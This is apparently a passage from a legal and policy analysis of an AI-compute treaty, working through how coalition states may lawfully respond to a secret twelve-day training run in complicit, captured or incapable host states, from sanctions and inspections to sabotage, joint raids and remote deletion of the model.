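Suppose a twelve-day training run begins on a thousand chips, and the coalition learns of it on the fourth day. The host has joined the treaty, which requires it to make reasonable efforts and to admit inspectors. The Security Council has done nothing.

| Host | What its government does | What other members may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Complicit | Denies that the site exists and refuses inspectors | Sanctions on persons, countermeasures against the state, and sabotage that stays below the level of force |
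| Captured | Orders a raid, which a police chief betrays | The same, though sanctions on the chief and the landlord fit better, along with a joint raid if the government agrees |
| Incapable | Reports the site, which a militia controls, and asks for help | Anything the government consents to, including sabotage or a raid by foreign troops, but no countermeasures |

Timing matters in all three, and the coalition would do better to ask for an inspection at once than to use the draft's full procedure for disputes. Under that procedure, the host would have five days to explain itself, until the ninth day. Once the Executive Council called for an inspection, the host would have another 24 hours to admit inspectors, who would arrive on the tenth day at the earliest, with two days left.

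The coalition could put heavy pressure on the complicit state's government but could not lawfully bomb the site, because protecting a training run is not an armed attack. The treaty could not override the UN Charter, even though Article XII might appear to permit a strike. Deleting the model remotely would be the best lawful option, if the coalition could do it without physical damage.

Broad countermeasures against the captured state would be lawful but might backfire, since they would punish the minister who ordered the raid along with the police chief who betrayed it. It would be better to ask the minister to authorise a joint raid without telling anyone in the local police. If the minister kept finding reasons to delay, the coalition could reasonably begin to treat the state as complicit.

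Foreigners could lawfully use the most force in the incapable state, even though it has done nothing wrong, because its government can invite them in. They would still have to protect anyone held captive on the site. If the government refused, perhaps because it feared restarting a war with the militia, the coalition would be limited to the milder responses, though in an extreme case it could plead necessity to justify quiet sabotage. The coalition should first ask what the government would accept instead, such as a cut in the power supply or an inspection negotiated with the militia.

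If the host had never joined the treaty, countermeasures would also be unavailable in the complicit and captured cases, because the host would probably have broken no duty. Members could sanction the people involved, refuse to trade with the host and argue their case at the Security Council, but they would have no clear right under present law to do more.
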